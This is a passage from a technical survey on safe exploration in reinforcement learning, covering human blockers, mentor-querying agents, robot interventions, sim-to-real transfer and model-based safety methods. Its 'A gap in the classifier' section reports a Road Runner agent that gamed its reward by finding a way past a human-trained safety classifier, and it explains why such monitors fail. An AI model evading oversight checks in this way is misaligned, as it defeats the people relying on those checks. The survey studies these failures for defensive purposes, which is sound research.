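For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents whose catastrophic actions a person blocked only at the beginning. After that, each catastrophic action went through but brought a penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped having them.

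In Pong the cause was forgetting, the same weakness of neural networks that intrinsic fear was designed to counter. The researchers took an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker and counted the catastrophic moves it still proposed. The table gives the number per episode.

| How the agent chose its actions | Learning continued | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
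| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent therefore needs protection for as long as it keeps learning, however well it has behaved so far.

### A gap in the classifier

The first Blocker for Road Runner failed. An agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the harder second level. Agents often learn this trick, and the Blocker stopped the usual version of it. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another version. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because that part of the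 screen looks different from the rest. The death rate rose almost to that of agents without oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The classifier's good results on held-out data didn't prevent this failure, because those data came from early in the agent's training. As the agent learns, it reaches situations the person never saw. It also tries many variations and repeats whatever is rewarded, so if a rewarded catastrophe gets past the classifier even once, the agent may learn to cause it regularly. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes.

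### The cost in human time

They also estimated how long a person has to watch:

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per decision, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The person therefore needed about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds).

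The middle number depends on how badly the agent behaves. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. The classifier therefore takes more human time to train when the agent is safer. One remedy they propose is an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them.

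Harder games need more human time because the dangers are spread out. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Watching those frames would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the method would not scale to such games.

The person could save time by watching only when the learner is near a known danger or in an unfamiliar place. But then the rule that calls the person must never miss a new danger, because the method should prevent catastrophes that could happen while nobody is watching.

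### Asking when there is much to learn

Mentee, the agent from Cohen and colleagues that leaves exploration to a mentor, is Bayesian and has beliefs about both its environment and the mentor's policy. At each step, it calculates its expected information gain, which is how much it expects these beliefs to change if the mentor takes over for one step, two steps, and so on. The larger the expected gain, the more likely Mentee is to ask the mentor to take over. When it doesn't ask, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

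The expected information gain shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose a slot machine pays out with some fixed probability, and the agent at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The first pull has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. After ten pulls, half of which paid out, the expected gain from another pull is 0.06 bits, and after 100 pulls it is 0.007 bits. An agent therefore has little reason to ask about a situation it already knows well.

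Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, but it would gain an infinite amount if its probability of asking stayed above some fixed level forever. Mentee is still guaranteed to eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

In one test, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid. One square in five contained a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step, and some others gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor, because it could return to the squares that gave rewards of 1. It also did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.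 Mentee asked the mentor for help on 6.7% of its steps.

The theorems don't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but on other steps it acts on its own beliefs, and it can enter a trap if it has generalised wrongly. The full version also has to weigh every environment that a computer program could describe, so the test used a much simpler set of beliefs about what each square contained.

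Cohen and colleagues think blocking is the better method if the mentor reliably recognises danger, because it interferes less with the agent. They doubt that mentors always do, since a mentor may be safe to copy but fail to notice when an agent proposes something dangerous. For example, a chemist who follows standard recipes may never combine two particular substances, yet may not see the risk if a robot proposes combining them.

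### Delegating to an adviser who avoids traps

Mentee's guarantees apply only in the limit and don't cover how often it asks before then. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains explicit bounds by assuming a much simpler world. The environment is one of N possible Markov decision processes, all known to the agent, each with a finite number of states and actions. At any step the agent can delegate, which means an adviser chooses the action and the agent observes the action and its result.

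The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have a probability above some minimum ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. It can otherwise perform poorly. For example, in a bandit problem where every action is safe, an adviser that picks at random among ten options meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1.

The agent uses Thompson sampling to choose which candidate to act on. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining candidate, the adviser might take that action in the current state. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser.

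Suppose, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, that an agent must open one of two unlabelled valves and knows that one of them would ruin the plant, but that it can also ask an adviser. The agent has two candidate hypotheses, one in which the left valve is safe and one in which the right valve is safe, and it draws the first. Under the second, the adviser would never open the left valve, so the agent lets the adviser choose. The adviser opens the left valve, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent never has to ask about these valves again.

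Kosoy proved that regret grows no faster than the three-quarter power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that, except with a small probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than its fourth root. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret rises by a factor of 1,000, so the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth. The bound on delegations rises only by a factor of ten.

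Both bounds also grow with the number of candidates. With ten times as many candidates, the bounds are about 32 times as large, ignoring logarithmic factors. Covering everything that might happen on a public road would require an enormous number of candidates, and the agent would have to update the probability of each one.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped the list of candidates and allowed infinitely many situations. They also changed what the agent tries to maximise. In their model, the payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs:

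μ₁ · μ₂ · μ₃ · … · μ_T

An agent with a 0.999 chance of surviving each of 1,000 steps has only a 0.37 chance of surviving them all. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps at 1%, the agent needs an average risk of about one in 100,000 per step. An average regret that shrinks towards zero is therefore too weak a goal. The difference between the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run and the agent's has to shrink towards zero as runs get longer.

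The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people can see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent gets all its information by asking the mentor, who answers by showing the action they would take.

For an answer to be useful later, similar situations must call for similar actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their version of this assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

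|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. Copying in x what the mentor did in x′ therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance. With L = 0.01 per unit, an answer from a situation 0.1 units away adds a risk of at most 0.001.

### Why rare questions are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't protect an agent that rarely asks for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent's chance of survival approaches zero in the worst case, even if its mentor is certain to survive.

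The proof divides the range of situations, from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. Each section has one right action, with a payoff of 1, and one wrong action. The wrong action is also harmless at the edges of the section, but towards the middle it becomes as dangerous as L permits. Because the two actions are equally good at every edge, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner predict the right action in the next.

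Suppose an agent takes a million steps, with L = 1 and 10,000 sections, and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in the at least 9,000 sections where it never asks, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each mistake carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average, but together the mistakes reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 0.001%.

The example is artificial, since the right action switches thousands of times within a small range for no reason an agent could discover. But it shows that the agent also needs a mentor whose behaviour follows some pattern.

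### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best possible learner can be forced to make when an opponent picks each situation. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation is matched by some policy in the class.

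For example, suppose an agent looks at spots on X-rays, and the mentor refers every patient whose spot is larger than some fixed limit. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1. If the limit can be any number, the class's Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always present a spot whose size is between the largest one the mentor left alone and the smallest one the mentor referred. The guarantee holds with a finite VC dimension if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated on particular values. Otherwise it requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

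The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action and adds a distance test. The agent finds the most similar case it has already asked about in which the mentor chose the action the agent now plans to take. If that case differs from the current one by more than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 mm, and the mentor has so far left a 3.0 mm spot alone and referred an 8.0 mm one.

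- For a 3.1 mm spot, the agent predicts "leave". The nearest "leave" answer is 0.1 mm away, so the agent acts on its own.
- For a 5.2 mm spot, it predicts "leave" again. The nearest "leave" answer is 2.2 mm away, so it asks. The mentor refers the patient, and the agent stores the answer.
- For a 5.1 mm spot, it still predicts "leave" and has to ask once more, although the mentor has just answered for a spot only 0.1 mm larger. That answer was "refer" and gives no support for leaving the spot alone. If the agent had predicted "refer", it could have acted.

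The distance test limits the harm of each mistake, and the learning method limits the number of mistakes. With L = 0.01 per millimetre, a mistake within the threshold adds a risk of at most 0.005. If the agent knows that the mentor's limit is 4, 5, 6 or 7 mm and always goes with the majority of the remaining limits, each mistake it learns about rules out at least half of them, so it learns about at most two. The agent also asks at random, so that it can learn about mistakes in familiar situations. If it does so on one step in ten, the expected number of mistakes is at most 20 however long the run is, and the total added risk is at most 20 × 0.005 = 0.1.

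A threshold of 0.05 mm would reduce this to 0.01, but the agent would have to ask about ten times as many questions to cover the same range of sizes. The algorithm uses a smaller threshold for longer runs. It chooses the threshold and the rate of random questions so that the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero.

### From survival to reward

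Avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee that an agent will achieve anything else. In a second paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets.

The proof divides the regret into the part that comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the part that comes from ending up in worse states. If each of the agent's actions leads to nearly the same next states as the mentor's action would, the agent and the mentor are unlikely to end up in different states. Even if they do, the agent can lose at most one point per step from then on. Multiplying a bound on the total added risk by T + 1 therefore gives a bound on regret. With a total added risk of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 10 points.

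The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is guaranteed only to come close to the mentor's reward. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre adviser, because it knows the candidate environments and can calculate the best policy for each.

The weakness of this result is that the learner may ask many questions. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on the regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

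| Numbers describing each situation | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent needs an earlier answer from a similar situation for nearly every situation it meets. The number of answers required grows exponentially with n, the number of measurements that describe a situation, as does the number of bins in Liaw and Plaut's algorithm. With one measurement, such as a spot's size between 0 and 20 mm, and a threshold of 0.5 mm, an agent with two actions needs about 80 answers. With three measurements over similar ranges it needs about 128,000, and with ten it needs more than 10¹⁶. Each image that the Atari Blocker received contained 25,200 numbers.

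Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely useful when n is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded answers at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask about everything. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and nobody has achieved that. Comparing raw images wouldn't work, because two photographs of a road can differ in only a few pixels even when one shows a child and the other doesn't.

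### Human takeover in robot learning

In robot learning, the person usually decides when to step in. In HIL-SERL, a well-known example from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets into difficulty. The system stores the operator's moves with both its demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and learns from both. This gives the robot an example of what to do instead, whereas a penalty would only mark its action as wrong.

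Learning from human interventions can be very quick. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor using camera images, with about 7 minutes of human supervision in a session of less than 15 minutes. Their method doesn't use a reward, but pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the action that the person overrode towards −1, then spreads these values to earlier moves. In 20 trials of each task after training, the robot always stopped for a person who suddenly stepped in front of it. It got past a moving person in 90% of trials and past fixed obstacles in 85%, and in the rest it collided with something or got stuck. Because the person's decisions are the only training signal, the robot isn't learning from outcomes alone.

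On harder tasks the operator has much more to do. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems on a real robot arm that learned to transfer a ring, insert a tube, plug in a USB connector, wipe a whiteboard and fold a towel. With HIL-SERL, a person controlled the robot for more than half of all training steps. The other three systems automate most of the interventions. AutoSERL uses a single demonstration to guide the robot back on course, and UniIntervene switches to a previously learned recovery policy when the robot's chances of success keep falling.

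| System | Training steps under human control | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

UniIntervene++ learns when to intervene while the robot learns the task. It uses a form of Q-learning to choose among three controllers: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers towards a point on a successful demonstration, and a program that plans movements and grips from the estimated positions of the objects. Using either of the last two reduces the reward, which discourages unnecessary help. The system also occasionally lets the robot work unaided to measure how good it has become. In the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate went from zero to 88%.

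The robot still needed as much help overall. Automatic or human interventions took up 56% of training steps, slightly more than the share under human control with HIL-SERL. The help came mainly from knowledge that people had supplied in advance, in the demonstrations and the program. When Lin and colleagues removed the program on two tasks, the robot learned neither. A person also stood ready to override the system, and did so mainly early in training, when the robot could get into unsafe states. The 0.8% figure counts only the steps that the person controlled, not the time spent watching.

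These comparisons measure how much labour a system saves and how well it finally works, but they don't count accidents. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes a system that starts from 20 successful demonstrations of each task and continues with human corrections. Its tests measure success without help, human intervention and speed, but they don't count accidents either. So it is unclear whether replacing a person's interventions with automatic ones makes training safer or more dangerous.

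### Slow and fallible mentors

A mentor who recognises danger also has to respond in time. The person watching Pong needed 0.8 seconds per decision, and a car at 100 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. Saunders and colleagues could slow the game down, and a program that edits files can wait for an answer. A car in traffic can't wait, so it has to predict the difficult moment and hand over control well before it. The theoretical models omit this problem because the mentor in all of them acts or answers before anything else happens.

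If no mentor can be reached, an agent can still decline to act, as Liaw and Plaut's does, provided that doing nothing is safe.

The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. Kosoy's requires an adviser who never enters a trap, even by accident. Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor, but they measure their agent's safety against the mentor's. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 63% chance of causing at least one within 10,000 steps, and an agent that matches this record has zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

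## Do simulators, recorded data and learned models remove the danger?

Mentors and fallback policies are meant to prevent mistakes on the real machine. Designers can also let the learner make its mistakes elsewhere. It can crash in a simulator, study recordings of someone else's actions, or test its plans in a model it has learned. Each of these can prevent a lot of harm, but only to the extent that the simulator, recordings or model match the real world.

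### Training in varied simulated conditions

A robot that falls 10,000 times in a simulator breaks nothing, so a model-free learner can explore there as much as it needs to. Simulation is also fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern simulators compress hours of real experience into minutes.

No simulator has exactly the right friction, masses and delays. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which designers draw these numbers at random from chosen ranges and train one policy on all the resulting versions. The shielded robot described earlier hit the wall on a wet floor because the braking in its model was too strong for that surface. If designers vary the braking in a simulator between 0.6 and 1 metre per second every second, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second can learn to start braking 3.4 metres from the wall, which is early enough to stop at any braking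 rate in that range.

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, describe the limits of randomisation. It usually varies only fixed quantities such as mass, so it can't represent a motor whose friction changes as it moves. Widening the ranges slows training and can make the policy too cautious. Randomisation also makes the policy more tolerant of the simulator's errors without correcting them.

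### Failures after transfer

*Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) reports moving a policy for pushing and turning a polystyrene cube from a simulator to a real robot. The policy succeeded in 99.2% of simulated episodes but reached only 19 of 25 goals (76%) in reality. It ran out of time in four of the six failures and pushed the cube out of the workspace in the other two. The main cause was that the real cube responded differently to the same pushes and turned too far or not far enough. The policy usually recovered, but it took an average of 78 steps instead of 26. The tests also dented and rounded the cube's corners, which mattered because the policy tended to pivot the cube on a corner.

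These failures did no harm, but the real robot failed about once in every four attempts. Anyone relying on the simulated failure rate of 0.8% would have expected about one failure in 125.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) also found that every robot policy it tested succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 paired episodes, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while only 10 went the other way. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place.

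Policies trained in simulation can also transfer well. In *AGILE* (2026), policies for five humanoid robot tasks, including standing up and dancing, all worked on real hardware. The main causes of failure during development were inaccurate simulation of motors and contacts, and policies whose movements were too aggressive for real motors. Randomisation and limits on the policy's movements fixed both problems.

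### Correcting the simulator

Engineers can reduce the gap by running the policy on the real robot and adjusting the simulator until the policy behaves the same way in both. This is hard with walking robots, because a small difference in the first step soon leads to a very different path. Dao and Fern therefore ignore the order of events and compare how often each joint angle, joint speed and policy action occurs. If a joint's recorded angles are 10, 20 and 30 degrees in the simulator and 12, 21 and 36 on the robot, the differences between the sorted values are 2, 1 and 6, which average 3. Their method adjusts the simulator to make such differences small, then trains the policy further. With less than five minutes of data from a real robot, it greatly reduced the robot's drift off course.

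Someone still has to run the uncorrected policy on the real robot to collect the data. Dao and Fern also aim to make the simulator accurate only around the policy's usual behaviour, so a learner that later explores new actions may leave the part they corrected.

### Averages that hide a dangerous case

Designers can add a limit on constraint cost to domain randomisation, but the learner usually has to meet it only on average across the simulated versions. Suppose a policy has a constraint cost of 0 in nine versions and 20 in the tenth. Its average cost is 2, which satisfies a limit of 3. If the real machine behaves like the tenth version, the real cost is 20.

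As and colleagues proved a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ · L_C / (1 − γ) · average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the simulator's predicted next states and the real ones. L_C is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With γ = 0.9, L_C = 0.5 and a mismatch of 0.2, a simulated cost of 2 guarantees a real cost of at most 2.9. Raising γ to 0.99 raises this bound to 11.9, because small errors have longer to build up.

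The mismatch between a simulator and the real machine can't be measured without running the machine, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between several versions of the simulator. Each version predicts the next state after an action, and the learner adds λ times the variance of these predictions to the action's cost. If three versions predict that a slow car will end up 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres from a wall, the variance is 0.01. If they predict 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 metres for a fast car, it is 0.64. With λ = 2, this adds 0.02 to the cost of driving slowly and 1.28 to the cost of driving fast. On two real robots, policies trained this way stayed within their safety limits without any practice on the robot, while policies trained with ordinary randomisation did not do so reliably.

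The guarantee holds only if the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch between the simulator and reality. If every version of the simulator leaves out tyre slip, their predictions for a fast corner will agree, and the method will add almost nothing to the cost of that corner even though the car will skid there.

### Learning from recordings

Q-learning can also train on recorded data, because each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, whoever chose the action. Training only on recorded data is called offline reinforcement learning. The learner takes no actions while it trains, so it can't do harm until somebody uses the finished policy.

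The difficulty comes from the maximum in the update rule. Suppose the recordings of the cliff grid come from a player who never fell. In the sixth cell above the cliff, the recorded moves have values of −7 for "right" and −9 for "up" and "left". The player never moved down from that cell, and the learner's neural network happens to estimate a value of −4 for that move. The update uses −4 because it is the highest value, so the cell looks better than it is, and the error spreads to earlier cells. A learner that could act would soon step down, fall and correct the estimate, but the offline learner can't do this, so its finished policy steps off the edge.

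This is the same over-estimation that makes Q-learning need extra samples, and it gets worse as the number of unrecorded actions grows.

Conservative value estimates counter this by lowering the estimated reward of unrecorded actions during training. The critic that Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed works similarly, but it raises estimates of risk instead. If the estimate for "down" drops from −4 to −12, "right" becomes the best move again. Another version learns a model from the recordings and subtracts more from the reward when the model is more uncertain.

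### Recordings without failures

A conservative learner avoids "down" because the move is missing from the data, not because it has learned about the cliff. It would avoid an unrecorded but harmless shortcut for the same reason. If the recordings contain no failures, the learner can stay close to what people have already done, but it can't distinguish dangerous departures from harmless ones.

An ordinary safety critic does worse on such data because it needs failures to learn from. A critic that assigns zero risk to every action, including the move off the cliff, fits the recordings perfectly, and more recordings of the same careful player don't help. Recovery RL avoided this problem by using deliberately recorded failures. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that its success depends heavily on how much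 the data cover, and that data are often scarce in tasks where safety matters.

They also argue that a learner with a very accurate simulator or a massive set of recordings doesn't need safe exploration, because it can finish learning before anyone uses it. Robots and self-driving cars rarely have either, so a policy trained in advance has to keep learning in the real world, where it encounters situations outside the region known to be safe.

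### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

A learned model can guide this further learning if the learner keeps track of how wrong the model might be. Most such methods keep a set of models consistent with the data so far. The set contains every model whose prediction for each state and action is within a margin βσ of the best estimate, where σ measures the model's uncertainty and β sets how cautious the margin is.

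The learner judges reward by the most optimistic plausible model and harm by the most pessimistic one. Suppose five models predict that a car will earn between 8 and 12 points on a faster route and cause between 0 and 4 units of harm. The learner assumes a reward of 12, which gives it a reason to explore the route, and a harm of 4. If the limit on harm is 3, it does not take the route yet. If driving on similar roads narrows the predicted harm to between 0 and 2, it can try the route.

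As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, apply this in two phases. The learner starts with at least one policy that people know is safe. In the first phase it ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy passes through the states where its model is most uncertain. This makes the model more accurate, so that it can confirm more policies as safe. It adds a new policy to the safe set if some policy already in the set satisfies

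pessimistic cost of the old policy + largest possible difference in cost ≤ limit

This extends SafeOpt's reasoning from the settings of a dial to whole policies. In the second phase, the learner searches the safe set for the policy with the highest reward.

The ActSafe paper proves that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the limit on expected cost and the learner eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The bound on the number of episodes this takes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The proof does not cover the practical version of ActSafe, which approximates this procedure with neural networks.

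### SOOPER step by step

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, explores and pursues its task at the same time. It works as follows:

1. **Prior policy.** The designers supply a cautious policy that they trained in a simulator or on recordings. It has to stay within the cost limit d under every plausible initial model.
2. **Running total.** During each episode, the agent adds up the constraint costs so far, discounting later ones by γ per step.
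3. **Future cost.** Before each action, the agent estimates the total cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds λσ, a multiple of the model's uncertainty, to the cost of every predicted step.
4. **Switch rule.** The agent takes its own action only if

   running total + γ^t × pessimistic future cost < d

   where t is the number of steps so far. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.
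5. **Planning.** Between episodes, the agent updates its model and improves its policy inside it.

Suppose the limit is 5, γ is 0.99, and a car has a running total cost of 2 after ten steps. For a gentle turn, the predicted future cost is 1.5 and uncertainty adds 1. The sum is 2 + 0.904 × 2.5 = 4.26, so the car may turn. For a sharp turn, the predicted cost is also 1.5, but uncertainty adds 3. The sum is 2 + 0.904 × 4.5 = 6.07, which is over the limit, so the prior policy takes over. Only the greater uncertainty rules out the sharp turn.

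The agent doesn't have to be cautious inside its own model, because a simulated crash does no harm. But a simulated run ends as soon as the switch rule would hand control to the prior policy. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from that point, so it learns to avoid triggering the switch whenever it can do better safely. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which improves the model. When the researchers removed the early endings, the agent kept running up high costs in two tasks, because it had not been trained to expect the prior policy to interrupt it.

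### The safety theorem and its assumptions

The safety theorem states that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the expected cost stays within d in every episode, including the first. It assumes that:

- the random noise in the system is Gaussian, although the researchers expect that similar kinds of noise would also work;
- the next state, the reward and the cost change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants;
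- the system's complexity has a known bound;
- the true system always lies within the set of plausible models, which is what "calibrated" means here;
- the prior policy is safe, and in every state its future cost is no higher than that of the best policy.

As with other fallback policies, the last assumption is hard to satisfy because it must also hold in states that the prior policy would never have reached by itself.

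Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody can determine a complexity bound of this kind in practice for a real machine. Calibration is also hard to check for neural networks. SOOPER trains several networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree, but networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

The pessimism that the theorem requires is very large. Its formula for λ is

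λ = C · γ / (1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β / σ_noise

where C depends on the highest possible cost and n is the number of values in the state. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 then adds 5.9 to the cost of each predicted step, more than the car's whole limit of 5. The researchers tried several values of λ on a task with a pole on a cart. More pessimism made the agent keep to the limit more consistently, and less gave higher rewards.

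The limit also applies to an average, so a single episode can exceed it. The researchers say their method leaves two problems open: keeping particular states safe with high probability, and learning from one continuous run without resets.

### How the two methods performed

In all five simulated tasks where the prior policy had learned under slightly wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when it started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded moves, and in a task where it saw only camera images.

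The agent then learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's energy, so a light touch counted for less than a crash. Over five repetitions, the agent ended up earning about twice as much reward as the prior policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The result was similar in a second version, where the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded moves of the real car, about ten minutes of driving by an earlier policy trained in a simulator.

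The ActSafe paper compares its model-based method with constrained policy optimization, which is model-free. In simulated navigation tasks with camera images, the cost limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe violated this limit much less than constrained policy optimization and two other model-based methods, but it earned slightly less reward than one of those model-based methods. With a simulated four-legged robot, ActSafe was safer and better at the task than constrained policy optimization.

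However, all the methods in these navigation tests first trained for 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4% of the total) with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Keeping an untrained neural network safe is impractical without prior knowledge, according to As and colleagues, who compare this period to supervised practice in a controlled setting. On a machine that can't survive a crash, somebody would have to make those 200 episodes safe by other means.

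### Prediction or prior knowledge?

Both methods combine a learned model with outside knowledge, so their results don't directly show which of the two prevents harm. The comparisons in the SOOPER paper don't show this either, because every method used the same prior policy and the same kind of model. Some of the paper's other tests are more informative.

One experiment with SOOPER used a navigation task with the goal halved in size to make it harder to find. Agents that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even when a fallback policy protected them. An agent that started from the prior policy and used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned slowly. SOOPER, which used the prior policy as both its starting point and its fallback, learned fastest. The prior knowledge therefore accounted for much of the learning speed as well as the safety.

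Pessimistic prediction also helps keep exploration safe. When As and colleagues removed the pessimism from ActSafe in two simple tasks, the agent broke the safety limits while exploring. The full version had no constraint cost in the ten episodes of exploration.

In an older experiment, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) counted failures to compare REINFORCE with a hybrid learner in two small grids that contained fire or water. The hybrid first explored at random for 50 episodes to learn a model. For the next 150, it generated random sequences of moves, used this model to predict their rewards and followed the most promising one. It then used its successful runs to start a REINFORCE learner, which continued for 1,000 episodes. The researchers also tested both learners with a blocker like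 the one Saunders and colleagues trained on a person's decisions.

| Learner | Failures in the fire grid | Failures in the water grid |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 162 | 188 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| REINFORCE with a blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid with a blocker | 7 | 22 |

Without a blocker, neither learner had any outside knowledge of danger, so the model itself must have reduced failures, by 70% in one grid and 47% in the other. But the hybrid still failed 49 times in the first grid and 100 in the second, since it had to enter the fire or water before its model could predict the result. Outside knowledge made the largest difference when the learner also had a model, partly because the hybrid produced better examples for training the blocker. After 1,000 steps of human supervision in the water grid, the hybrid's blocker made the right decision 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the other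 learner's blocker.

### How the safe zone and the model limit each other

Yang and colleagues examined how far a learner can get by alternating between improving its model and exploring safely. Their learner keeps a list of possible next states for each state and action. Its feasible zone contains the actions for which every possible next state is safe and leaves an action in the zone available. The learner collects data only inside this zone.

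Suppose a robot can push a crate with a strength of 1, 2 or 3, and the crate must not move more than 3 metres. The designers know that a push of 1 moves it at most 2 metres, but a stronger push might move it 5 metres. They also know that the distance changes by at most 1 metre per unit of strength.

- The robot tries a push of 1, and the crate moves 1.2 metres. A push of 2 can therefore move it at most 2.2 metres, so that push is now feasible.
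- A push of 2 moves it 1.9 metres, so a push of 3 can move it at most 2.9 metres and is feasible too.

If the designers knew only that the distance changes by at most 2 metres per unit, the robot could conclude after the first test only that a push of 2 might move the crate as far as 3.2 metres. It would never try that push, although it is safe. Yang and colleagues call this an equilibrium, in which the learner can't enlarge the zone without a better model and can't improve the model without leaving the zone.

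Yang and colleagues proved that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it also rule out some possibilities outside it. This requires some form of continuity, such as the limit of 1 metre per unit. If similar pushes could have unrelated effects, the robot couldn't learn anything about a stronger push from any number of safe ones. A learned model can therefore extend existing knowledge about danger but can't replace it. They conclude that safe exploration is almost impossible when the environment is completely unknown. Their theory covers only systems without randomness, and it assumes that the learner can start each run from any state.

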